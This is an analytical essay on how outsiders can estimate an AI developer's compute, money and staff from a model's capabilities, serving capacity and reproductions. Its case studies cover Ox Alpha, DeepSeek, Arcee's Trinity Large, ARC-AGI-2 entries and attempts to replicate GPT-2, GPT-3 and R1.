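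Suppose an outsider in August 2026 had judged Ox Alpha about as capable as Grok 4 and allowed for one year of progress. Their estimate would have been about 50 times the formula's figure for Ox Alpha's base training with g at 3, and two to three times that figure with g at 60.

A model can outperform one released only months earlier despite using less training compute, so ranking models' compute by their benchmark scores can give the wrong order. Meta's Llama 3 70B came out eight months before DeepSeek-V3 and took about twice as much compute to train, but did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to V3's improved architecture, and thought DeepSeek might also have had better data.

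Distillation makes the problem worse, because the company that trains the student doesn't pay to train the teacher. In the last part of R1's training, DeepSeek trained V3's base model on about 800,000 example answers, most of them written by an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI estimated that the answers totaled 6.4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them twice. By the formula, that takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's base training. Epoch AI considered this enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

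DeepSeek had generated those answers with its own model, so it had already paid for the reinforcement learning behind them. A company that collected similar answers from someone else's model would get much of the benefit without that expense. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, in which case part of the compute behind DeepSeek's models was OpenAI's.

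The amount of training after the base stage also varies widely. R1's later training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, but R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported results for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. An outsider who applied the formula only to base training would miss about 5% of the compute for R1 but, by Cursor's account, about 75% for Composer 2.

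Outsiders can't safely assume that a company's new flagship model took more compute to train than its last one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 early in 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the base stage.

Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering. A reasoning model can write anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of tokens before giving its answer, and it usually does better on hard problems when it writes more. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for GLM-5.3-Flash. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations and one of 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as many, though the training compute is the same. A high score may therefore mean that the developer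 spent heavily on training, or only that the tester let the model write many tokens before answering.

### Serving capacity as a clue

Ox Alpha's ability to handle huge traffic seemed to be better evidence of its builder's resources than its test scores. tbreak wrote that the advertised capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day reduced the number of companies that could plausibly be running the model.

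Serving a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so the number of chips needed is

chips = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters / (peak speed × utilisation)

A capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day is about 1.16 billion tokens a second. With 18 billion active parameters, and two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If Z.ai's unnamed chips match the H800's peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 20% utilisation, it would need about 139,000 of them.

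Traffic during the test was much lighter. News Anyway reports about 23 trillion tokens over six days on OpenRouter. Global Times and UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Zhipu AI shares jump* both give a total of 62 trillion, which probably also includes OpenCode's traffic.

| Traffic | Tokens a day | Chips if nothing is cached | Chips if 90% is cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed capacity | 100 trillion | 139,000 | 14,000 |
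| Reported total for the test week | 8.9 trillion | 12,300 | 1,200 |
| OpenRouter only | 3.8 trillion | 5,300 | 530 |

Caching makes such a difference because a coding agent sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. Suppose an agent begins with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions and adds 1,000 tokens at each step. After 50 steps it has sent about 2.2 million tokens, but only 69,000 of them, or 3%, were new. The operator can store, or cache, its earlier calculations for the rest and reuse them, but the platform still counts all 2.2 million tokens as traffic.

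Cached tokens still take some chip time, because the chips have to keep the stored results in memory and read them for every new token. The last column of the table ignores this. Prices give some idea of how much time they take. The hosting company Featherless charges $0.15 per million tokens for new input and $0.03 for cached input, according to its page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*. If a cached token takes a fifth as much chip time as a new one, and 90% of tokens are cached, the claimed capacity would take about 39,000 chips. The 90% is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it.

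The other inputs are uncertain too. If utilisation was 10%, all the chip counts double. Utilisation is often low during text generation, because the chips have to read a large part of the model from memory for each new token and can't calculate while they wait. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3-Flash* that its chips were limited mainly by the capacity and speed of their memory, and that better software tripled their performance during development. An outsider who knew the exact type of chip could therefore still have been wrong by a factor of three.

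Outsiders didn't know the number of active parameters during the preview either. If Ox Alpha had used 37 billion, like V3, the same traffic would have needed twice as many chips. The formula also leaves out the extra computation that attention needs as conversations get longer.

Z.ai says the preview ran entirely on Chinese chips, and according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), it was the company's first use of a Chinese cluster for traffic on such a scale. Z.ai also said that the system could run across tens of thousands of chips and that its cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream NVIDIA chips. UDLAP Observatorio Global puts the cluster at 100,000 chips. These statements are compatible with the claimed capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day if most of the input was cached. If Z.ai's chips were a third as fast as an H800, 100,000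 of them could process about 24 trillion new tokens a day at 20% utilisation, so at least three quarters of the 100 trillion would have to come from the cache. Z.ai wants to show what it can do without American chips, and no outsider has published measurements that would confirm its statements.

Comparing Ox Alpha's capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day with other companies' traffic would also have made the builder look bigger than it was. Tunguz (2025) collected traffic figures from the year before. Google was processing 32.7 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, and Together AI, which hosts open models, was processing 2 trillion a day that September. His table mistakenly gives 0.057 trillion for Microsoft's Foundry service. The Microsoft statement he quotes, 50 trillion tokens in a month, works out at 1.7 trillion a day.

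But this compares a claimed maximum with real use. The figures were also a year old, and Google's traffic had doubled in the two months before July 2025. Companies' token counts also cover models of very different sizes, and a trillion tokens from a small model may take far less hardware than a trillion from a large one. The OpenRouter traffic for Ox Alpha was only about twice what Together AI had been handling a year earlier.

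A medium-sized company could have afforded a free week on this scale. News Anyway gives the model's launch price on OpenRouter as $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, 62 trillion tokens would have cost users between $4.7 million and $15.5 million, before any discount for cached input. Z.ai had raised about $560 million when it listed its shares in January, though its 2025 revenue was only 724 million yuan, or about $100 million. An outsider who considered only companies with traffic like Google's would have wrongly ruled out Z.ai.

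## Does a highly capable model imply a large organisation?

Ruling out Z.ai because it handled less traffic than Google would have been an example of a common argument about capable models. The argument is that a highly capable model needs a lot of computing power, that much computing power costs a lot of money, and only a large organisation has that much money. If each of these three steps held in 80% of cases and the failures were independent, all three would hold in only about half of cases.

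"Large" is also ambiguous. An organisation can have many employees, a lot of capital or a lot of chips, and some developers have only one or two of these.

### The case for the inference

The argument is strongest for the models that take the most compute to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amortised cost of training such models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Amortised cost includes only the share of the chips' cost that corresponds to the part of their useful life used in the training run.

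At that rate, if the largest run of 2023 cost $40 million, the largest run of 2027 would cost $1.3 billion, with $640 million and $2.8 billion at the low and high ends of the range. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued, so that only the best-funded organisations could pay for them. Buying the chips takes even more money, because the owner has to pay upfront for their whole working life.

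Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek's H800s reached while training V3, that much computation would occupy about 190,000 of them for three months. Newer chips are faster, so xAI would have needed fewer, but a start-up could hardly rent a cluster on that scale.

Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the biggest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. OpenAI had around 2,000 employees in December 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up*, which cites the Financial Times.

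An outsider who knew that a model had taken as much compute to train as Grok 4 could reasonably look for a very rich developer, but outsiders usually know only what the model can do.

### High scores from a tiny model

Inferring large compute from high capability fails most clearly for narrow skills. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that a network with only 7 million parameters solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models did worse, including DeepSeek's R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

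This network, the Tiny Recursive Model, has only two layers. It keeps a draft answer and a set of hidden working values, and updates them alternately. It is a simpler version of an earlier design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) explains that the earlier design learned to solve hard puzzles from about a thousand examples, without pretraining. Unlike R1, a network trained only on puzzles can't write software or hold a conversation.

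A high score on one kind of puzzle is no evidence that a model took much compute to train. Competence across many unrelated tasks is better evidence, and testers can check for it quickly. An hour of using Ox Alpha was enough to tell that it was not a specialised puzzle solver.

The paper's only author works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. Samsung is one of the world's largest companies, but building a model this small doesn't require an employer of that size.

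### One person in first place

In early February 2026 Johan Land, an independent researcher, held the top verified score on ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his system, which he developed over several months in the autumn of 2025. It solved 72.9% of the puzzles in a test set he couldn't see. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was second with 54.2%. If the leaderboard had hidden the names, an outsider could easily have concluded that some company was well ahead of OpenAI.

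Land used other companies' models rather than training his own. For each puzzle, his system collects up to 29 separate solutions, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts start from a text version of the puzzle, some start from a picture, and others involve writing a program that produces the answer. If the early solutions agree strongly, the system skips the rest.

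Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the solutions, including the reasoning, and chooses the two that seem most likely to be right. A first choice gets 2 points and a second choice gets 1. The benchmark allows two guesses, so the system submits the two grids with the most points. Land used judges because the most common answer to the hardest puzzles is often wrong. On the public test set, the judges' choices solved seven more grids than a simple majority vote would have.

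GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% by itself at its highest effort setting, for $1.90 a puzzle. Land's system scored 20 points more for $38.99 a puzzle, about 20 times the price. The hidden test set has 120 puzzles, so Land's verified run cost about $4,700, excluding anything Land spent on development. The third-placed entry, at 54.0%, was also built around another company's model. The firm Poetiq built it using Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the top three places therefore went to builders using somebody else's model.

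Land's result shows that a highly capable system doesn't imply a large organisation, because one person with a modest budget built the most capable system on that benchmark. The result doesn't refute the same inference about models, because Land's system could not have produced any solutions without GPT-5.2 and the other models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had paid to train.

His dependence on those companies affected how his system ran. During a test on the public puzzles, 84% of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, time-outs and server errors. In the verified run, OpenAI's privacy setting disabled the tools that let the model run and correct its own programs. An outsider could look for such signs. An anonymous service that repeatedly fails when OpenAI's does is probably sending requests there.

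Land expected his lead to shrink as the companies improved their models, and noted that new releases had already narrowed it by the time he published. A system of this kind can outperform every individual model for a few months without giving its builder a lasting advantage over the models' developers.

### Renting the chips

Arcee AI, an American start-up, went a step further than Land. It rented chips and trained a large model of its own, Trinity Large, which it released in January 2026. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the model's size as 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and the training data as 17 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

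C ≈ 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 40% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3. Arcee started from random values and made its own tokenizer, so this is not a case like Composer 2, where most of the general training had already happened elsewhere.

Lucas Atkins, Arcee AI's chief technology officer, explained in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 64 chips had been enough when the company specialised in further training of other developers' models. It trained Trinity Large for 33 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's B300 chips. Another company, Prime Intellect, managed the cluster.

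Arcee put the cost at $20 million. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* attributes all of it to the 33-day training run, but Arcee's own announcement used the figure for four models and six months of work, including salaries, data and storage. Arcee's version is more plausible. The run took about 1.6 million chip-hours, so spending $20 million on it would mean about $12 per chip-hour, six times the rate DeepSeek assumed for its older H800s.

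Using a lot of compute therefore does imply spending a lot of money, but a start-up could afford the amount in this case, though at great risk. VentureBeat reports Arcee's total capital as just under $50 million. The chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Interconnects that the company had committed 65% to 70% of its capital to the models and had largely stopped looking for revenue while it built them. Such a company can afford one attempt, perhaps two. If ten start-ups each try once and one succeeds, outsiders will hear mostly about that one, and $20 million will seem a more reliable estimate of the price than it is.

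Trinity Large was also not a frontier model. Atkins said that his team had aimed for the level of the GLM-4.5 base model, which Z.ai had released the previous July, because they couldn't know what competitors would have six months later. Arcee could not have done a much larger run. At the pace of the Trinity run, its cluster would have needed 34 years to do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

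### Capital without a large staff

DeepSeek is the best counterexample to the inference that a well-funded developer has a large staff. Tom's Hardware put its workforce at about 160, less than a tenth of OpenAI's. The site also reported that DeepSeek had invested over $500 million in its technology and was funding itself. If Patel and colleagues' higher estimate of $1.6 billion for servers is right, that is about $10 million in servers per employee.

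DeepSeek's money came from its parent company, High-Flyer. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* describes High-Flyer as one of China's most successful hedge funds, managing around $8 billion, down from about $15 billion in 2021. A hedge fund invests mainly other people's money, so High-Flyer couldn't simply spend the $8 billion on AI, but it clearly wasn't a small business. An outsider looking for a company with thousands of AI staff would have missed DeepSeek, but could well have found it by looking for a company that had bought thousands of NVIDIA chips.

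The figure of 160 is uncertain. A Hoover Institution study traced the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers, more people than the company supposedly employed. Such a list can include former employees, interns and outside collaborators, so both numbers may be right. Even if DeepSeek had 300 employees, that would still be far fewer than 2,000.

Recruitment from abroad would also have been a poor clue. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* reports that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Someone watching for Chinese engineers returning from American companies would have missed most of the team.

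Arcee was smaller still, with 30 people, 13 of whom worked on the models every day. But this count leaves out much of the labour. A third company, DatologyAI, prepared all the data for base training and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial text for it. The technical report names 16 people from Arcee and seven from Prime Intellect, and credits DatologyAI as a team. Arcee was open about this, and the model's download page, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, lists both partners. If a small company kept its suppliers secret, outsiders who learned its headcount would underestimate how many people it takes to build such a model.

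Arcee also saved labour by using published research. It adopted Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, partly because Moonshot AI had recently used it successfully for a Kimi model. It also modified a technique from DeepSeek-V3 for spreading work evenly among the model's experts. Other companies' employees had already done the experiments showing that these methods could work on a large scale.

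Comparing 160 employees with 2,000 exaggerates how many more researchers OpenAI needed, because many people at a company with popular products don't train models. At Arcee, by contrast, Atkins said that the same people trained its models and worked with customers, and that the company would not have finished Trinity Large if it had kept serving ten customers at once. A large staff often means that a company sells a lot, which it may do with or without a capable model.

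The four cases compare as follows:

| Builder | Staff | Money | Computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 160 | Over $500 million invested; other estimates are higher | 2,048 chips for V3, perhaps 50,000 shared with its parent | R1, close to OpenAI's o1 |
| Arcee AI | 30, plus two partner companies | $20 million for four models | 2,048 rented chips for 33 days | An open model aimed at the level of GLM-4.5 |
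| Johan Land | 1 | About $4,700 for the verified test; development cost unknown | Other companies' models, paid for by use | First place on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau, Samsung | 1 author | Unknown | Unknown, for a 7-million-parameter model | Good at puzzles only |

### Does AI-written code make headcount less informative?

Land built his system with AI tools, which helped with the design as well as the code. If programmers can hand most of their work to such tools, a small staff will become weaker evidence that a company couldn't have built a particular system.

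One of the largest published examples comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He set up about 50 automated workflows, in which one instance of Claude wrote or corrected code and at least two others checked it for mistakes. Up to 64 instances worked at a time. After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests, and he adopted it.

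Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this by hand. 11 days is about a hundredth of those three person-years. The estimate is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. The 11 days also exclude later work, such as 11 rounds of security review and fixes for 19 bugs that the translation introduced. But even if he overestimated the labour saved by a factor of ten, one person still did the work of about ten.

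The task suited AI unusually well. The agents had a working original to copy, and Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could quickly check whether their code was right. There is no such test for training a new model. Arcee's run looked healthy at first, with graphs like those of the company's smaller models. After about a trillion tokens, some of the model's experts began behaving erratically, and the team had to work out why while it was paying for 2,048 chips.

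How much a team can shrink depends on how its members spend their time. If writing code takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, a team of N people can do the same work with

N × [(1 − s) + s / k]

people. Suppose 30 people spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part 100 times faster. The company then needs 18 people. Even infinitely fast coding would not reduce the number any further than that, because the other 60% of the work remains. To train a frontier model with a handful of people, a developer would also need AI that could choose experiments, interpret the results and rescue a failing run. AI can't shorten the wait for the chips in the same way either, unless it finds a more efficient training method.

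A company may also use AI to take on more projects with the staff it has. Sumner says that without Claude his team would never have attempted the translation and would have kept fixing faults one at a time. Bun didn't need to advertise for three engineers, but the job used about $165,000 of AI services at Anthropic's public prices. An outsider who watches only job advertisements would miss a project like this, though the AI supplier could see it in its records.

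Modest help from AI could still weaken the inference considerably, because there are so many small teams. In an invented example, ten large companies each have a 50% chance of producing a highly capable model this year, and a thousand small teams each have a 0.1% chance. On average the large companies produce five such models and the small teams produce one, so a new anonymous model has a 17% chance of coming from a small team. If AI raises each small team's chance to 0.5%, the small teams also produce five on average, and the probability rises to 50%, even though each large company is still 100 times as likely to succeed as each small team.

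### Which kind of size each capability supports

The original argument goes wrong by treating every capability and every kind of size alike. A more careful version starts with what outsiders have observed and asks which resources somebody must have had:

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A high score on one kind of puzzle | Very little about size | Staff, capital and chips |
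| A high score from a service that may call other models | Somebody paid to train the models underneath | Everything about the size of the service's builder |
| A broadly capable model, about level with open models from six months earlier | Perhaps $20 million, and the use of about 2,000 chips for a month | Whether the developer owns chips or has more than a few dozen staff |
| A broadly capable model close to the best of its time | Probably a research budget of hundreds of millions of dollars | Whether the developer has hundreds of staff or thousands |
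| Separate evidence of a training run as large as Grok 4's | Capital of around a billion dollars and a very large cluster | How many of the staff worked on the model |

The third row depends on a single case, Arcee. The fourth depends mainly on DeepSeek, whose investment exceeded $500 million, and Z.ai, which spent about $450 million on research and development in 2025. Neither company needed all of that money for one model, and distillation or better training methods could lower the figures further.

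None of the rows supports the conclusion that a developer has a large staff. For Ox Alpha, the fourth row would have correctly indicated a well-funded developer. Z.ai would have stayed on the list no matter how few people it employed.

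## What does a successful or failed reproduction show?

Some outsiders try to rebuild a model or get the same result another way, rather than reason about what its developer must have had. If two students succeed on rented chips, the task evidently doesn't require a company of thousands. But the students already know that the task can be done, which the original developer didn't, and they often have the developer's paper and other people's code.

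A success therefore sets an upper limit on what is needed, and only for groups in a similar position. If a group with resources r succeeds at time t using information I, then

minimum needed (t, I) ≤ r

The minimum falls as chips get cheaper and developers publish more, so the original developer may have needed far more than r. It may also have used more than it needed. A successful reproduction doesn't identify the original developer either. It can add small organisations to the list of candidates without ruling out large ones, which could have done the same thing with equally few resources.

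A failed reproduction is usually much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an outsider gives a published method a 50% chance of working. A team of beginners has a 30% chance of reproducing the result if the method works, and a 2% chance of reporting success by mistake if it doesn't. A reported success has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.02 = 15 and raises the probability that the method works to 94%. A failure has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71, and lowers the probability only to 42%, because beginners would probably fail even if the method works. If an expert team with a 90% chance of reproducing a working method fails, the probability drops to 9%.

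Five independent failures by beginners would lower it to 16%. But teams that all lack the same unpublished detail will fail for the same reason, so their failures together may be little more evidence than a single failure. The testers who couldn't confirm Reflection 70B's scores had better evidence, because they ran the weights its developer had published and didn't have to rebuild the model.

The value of a success also depends on how closely the attempt matches the original:

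| What should match | What goes wrong if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The cost leaves out what somebody else spent on the model the attempt began with |
| Training data | The result may come from better data, or from answers that the original model wrote |
| Method | The attempt may reach the same score by another route and leave the published method untested |
| Tests | The two scores aren't comparable |
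| Level of performance | A weaker model may need only a small part of the resources |

### Two attempts at GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse. That June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had never before used this type of network or TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. He estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800, with the money going on data preparation and tests. That figure excludes the largest expense, the week-long training run, because Google let him use the chips for free.

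Leahy had published sample texts and scores with the announcement. His scoring code had let training text into the tests, though, and the samples came from a half-trained version of the model. OpenAI then helped him to measure its perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about each next word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does as badly as if it were guessing among 10 equally likely words. Leahy gave the results in an *Addendum*:

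| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He now doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. Yet it had as many parameters as the full GPT-2, and he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He had collected his own training text, guessed at settings that OpenAI's paper didn't give, and chosen a different training algorithm because the usual one needed too much memory. An outsider who knew only the models' sizes and the hardware used to train them would have expected similar performance.

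This failure was poor evidence that GPT-2 was hard to copy. Leahy thought he had found the faults in his setup and could easily fix them, but he chose to stop and not release the model.

Two master's students at Brown University came closer later that year. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from other researchers, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI hadn't released its training text, so they rebuilt it as best they could from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model had about the same perplexity as GPT-2 on most test texts. Google donated the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

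By late 2019, two able students with donated computing, a published paper and somebody else's working code could roughly match GPT-2 on these tests. This weakened the case for withholding the model, which was the students' main point. When OpenAI published the full version, it acknowledged in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that motivated groups could replicate language models without its help. The students' result doesn't show that OpenAI had spent $50,000, or that two students could have built GPT-2 before OpenAI demonstrated that it was worth building.

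Similar perplexity doesn't guarantee similar performance on other tests. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) was still trying to find out why OpenAI's original weights were better at following instructions than his own GPT-2-style models. He had also just found a bug in his evaluation code that changed some scores but not that result.

The Brown students made later attempts easier by publishing their training text. Four years later, people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20. The full model is 12 times as large, so the $20 isn't comparable with the Brown students' $50,000. It also doesn't show what anyone could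 have done in 2019, because the recipe used chips and training data that didn't exist then.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was much harder to copy. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread. He counted a model as a replication only if it was trained from random initial values, used the same architecture as the original and scored within 2% of it on the same benchmarks.

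By this definition, the first replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months later. Its average score on 14 benchmarks was about 2% lower than GPT-3's, so it only just qualified. Cottier calls his threshold somewhat arbitrary, and with a 1% threshold he would have found no replication.

DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, after only seven months, so the 23-month gap doesn't show that nobody else could build such a model sooner. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, and for a year the public record contained no sign of it. Cottier also found nine models of GPT-3's type whose developers hadn't set out to replicate it, so an outsider who counted only declared replications would have missed them.

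Cottier estimated what GPT-3 and its replication cost, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

If these estimates are right, an outsider who used Meta's total to estimate OpenAI's would have underestimated it by a factor of eight. Meta had newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, as well as better public software and two more years of published research. The ranges are wide because Cottier was also estimating from outside.

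He also considered how far skill could substitute for money. A group with $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, because it would have had little money to spare for mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. A cheap success may therefore mean that the team was unusually good and that few others could repeat it at that price.

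The only other declared attempt Cottier knew of, GPT-NeoX by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, hadn't succeeded by the time he wrote. He thought that a lack of ready-made code had delayed it by about two months and a lack of data by about a month. He generally considered computing power the main obstacle to building such models, and expertise the next. OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings, and EleutherAI had used them, so EleutherAI's failure was no sign that OpenAI had kept an essential secret.

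Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thought they had mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities above donated computing and free software in speeding up later models. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have discovered how useful such a model was for another six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Anyone who reproduces a model already knows it is useful, so the cost of the reproduction doesn't include the cost of finding that out.

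Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this type up to mid-2022 had come from a company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. This supports the link between capability and company size for that period, but the study covers few cases and could not include unannounced models.

### DeepSeek-R1 for $30

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and an outline of the method but not the training data or many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attempts to reconstruct the missing parts. One of the earliest was TinyZero, by a group led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Press headlines included Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*.

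In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 3 billion parameters, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training rewarded right answers and correct formatting. The model learned to try combinations and check its results, although nobody had shown it examples of such reasoning.

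The $30 run by Pan's group is good evidence for the central claim in DeepSeek's paper, that a model can learn to reason in this way from rewards alone. If the claim were false, the group would probably not have got this result. But the result was just as likely whether DeepSeek spent $6 million or $1 billion developing R1, so it can't settle the argument over DeepSeek's published costs.

The $30 also leaves out Alibaba's work. If Alibaba trained the small Qwen model on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, the usual formula gives

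C ≈ 6 × 3 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

At the price DeepSeek reported for V3's base training, that much computation would cost about $430,000, or about 14,000 times the cost of the run that made headlines. That run also produced a model that could play one number game, whereas R1 could do mathematics, write software and answer general questions.

Two other projects from early 2025 relied on a stronger model's answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to match OpenAI's o1, whose method was secret, by training a Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%. The solutions came at first from Google's Gemini and in a later version from R1, according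 to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Open-R1 is Hugging Face's attempt to rebuild DeepSeek's whole process in public. It collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 solve each one two to four times.

| Project | Starting model | Training material | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Rewards in one number game | Not applicable |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 questions with solutions from Gemini | 57% |
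| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 220,000 problems with solutions from R1 | 37% |
| DeepSeek's own small model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning | 56% |

The s1 training run must have been very cheap. If the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens and the team trained on them five times, the formula gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take eight chip-hours at the pace of DeepSeek's V3 run. But the team had first gathered 59,000 questions with solutions and selected the best 1,000. More importantly, both s1 and Open-R1 distilled a model that somebody else had paid to develop, so we can infer very little from their low costs about what the teacher cost to develop.

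The best comparison for Open-R1's model is the last row of the table, a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Open-R1's model scored 19 percentage points lower on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about six problems and may be partly luck. On MATH500, another set of problems, the scores were much closer, at 90.6% and 92.8%. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Open-R1's results as competitive with R1's. Zhang and colleagues point out that some MATH500 questions had leaked into several public training sets, including Open-R1's, so the MATH500 score is weak support for that claim. The gap on AIME doesn't show that DeepSeek's account was wrong, because DeepSeek used more varied data and started from a different version of the Qwen model.

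The survey lists 15 replications that used reinforcement learning, as TinyZero did. Fourteen started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models or a descendant of one. If something in Alibaba's base training made the method work unusually well, all 14 would have benefited, so they aren't independent confirmations. Xiaomi built the other on its own base model, which makes it a more useful check than another Qwen model would have been. None of the 15 had more than 32 billion parameters, while R1's base has 671 billion. They support the method at a smaller scale, but none reproduced R1 itself.

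### Small models and Claude Mythos Preview's findings

Outsiders can also try to reproduce a model's results using existing models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to a small group of organisations and published some of the flaws as examples. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find such flaws, then gave the code from those examples to small, openly available models. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models AISLE tested detected the flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. On another flaw the results varied widely, and one model classified the code as safe.

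The obvious objection is that AISLE had, in its own words, "isolated the relevant code". One user in the Hacker News thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* argued that this made a big difference. Mythos had to find the flaws in large programs, whereas the small models received a short passage already known to contain one.

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, later added a check that strengthens the objection. He gave the models the same code after its maintainers had repaired it. Only one model reliably recognised that it was now safe, and a second did so some of the time. Three others reported a flaw in every run, so a programmer couldn't use their reports to judge whether that code was safe. Even a much better model would be hard to use without a way to filter its reports. If one passage in 10,000 has a serious flaw and the model wrongly flags 10% of the others,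 the programmer has to find the flaw among about 1,000 false alarms.

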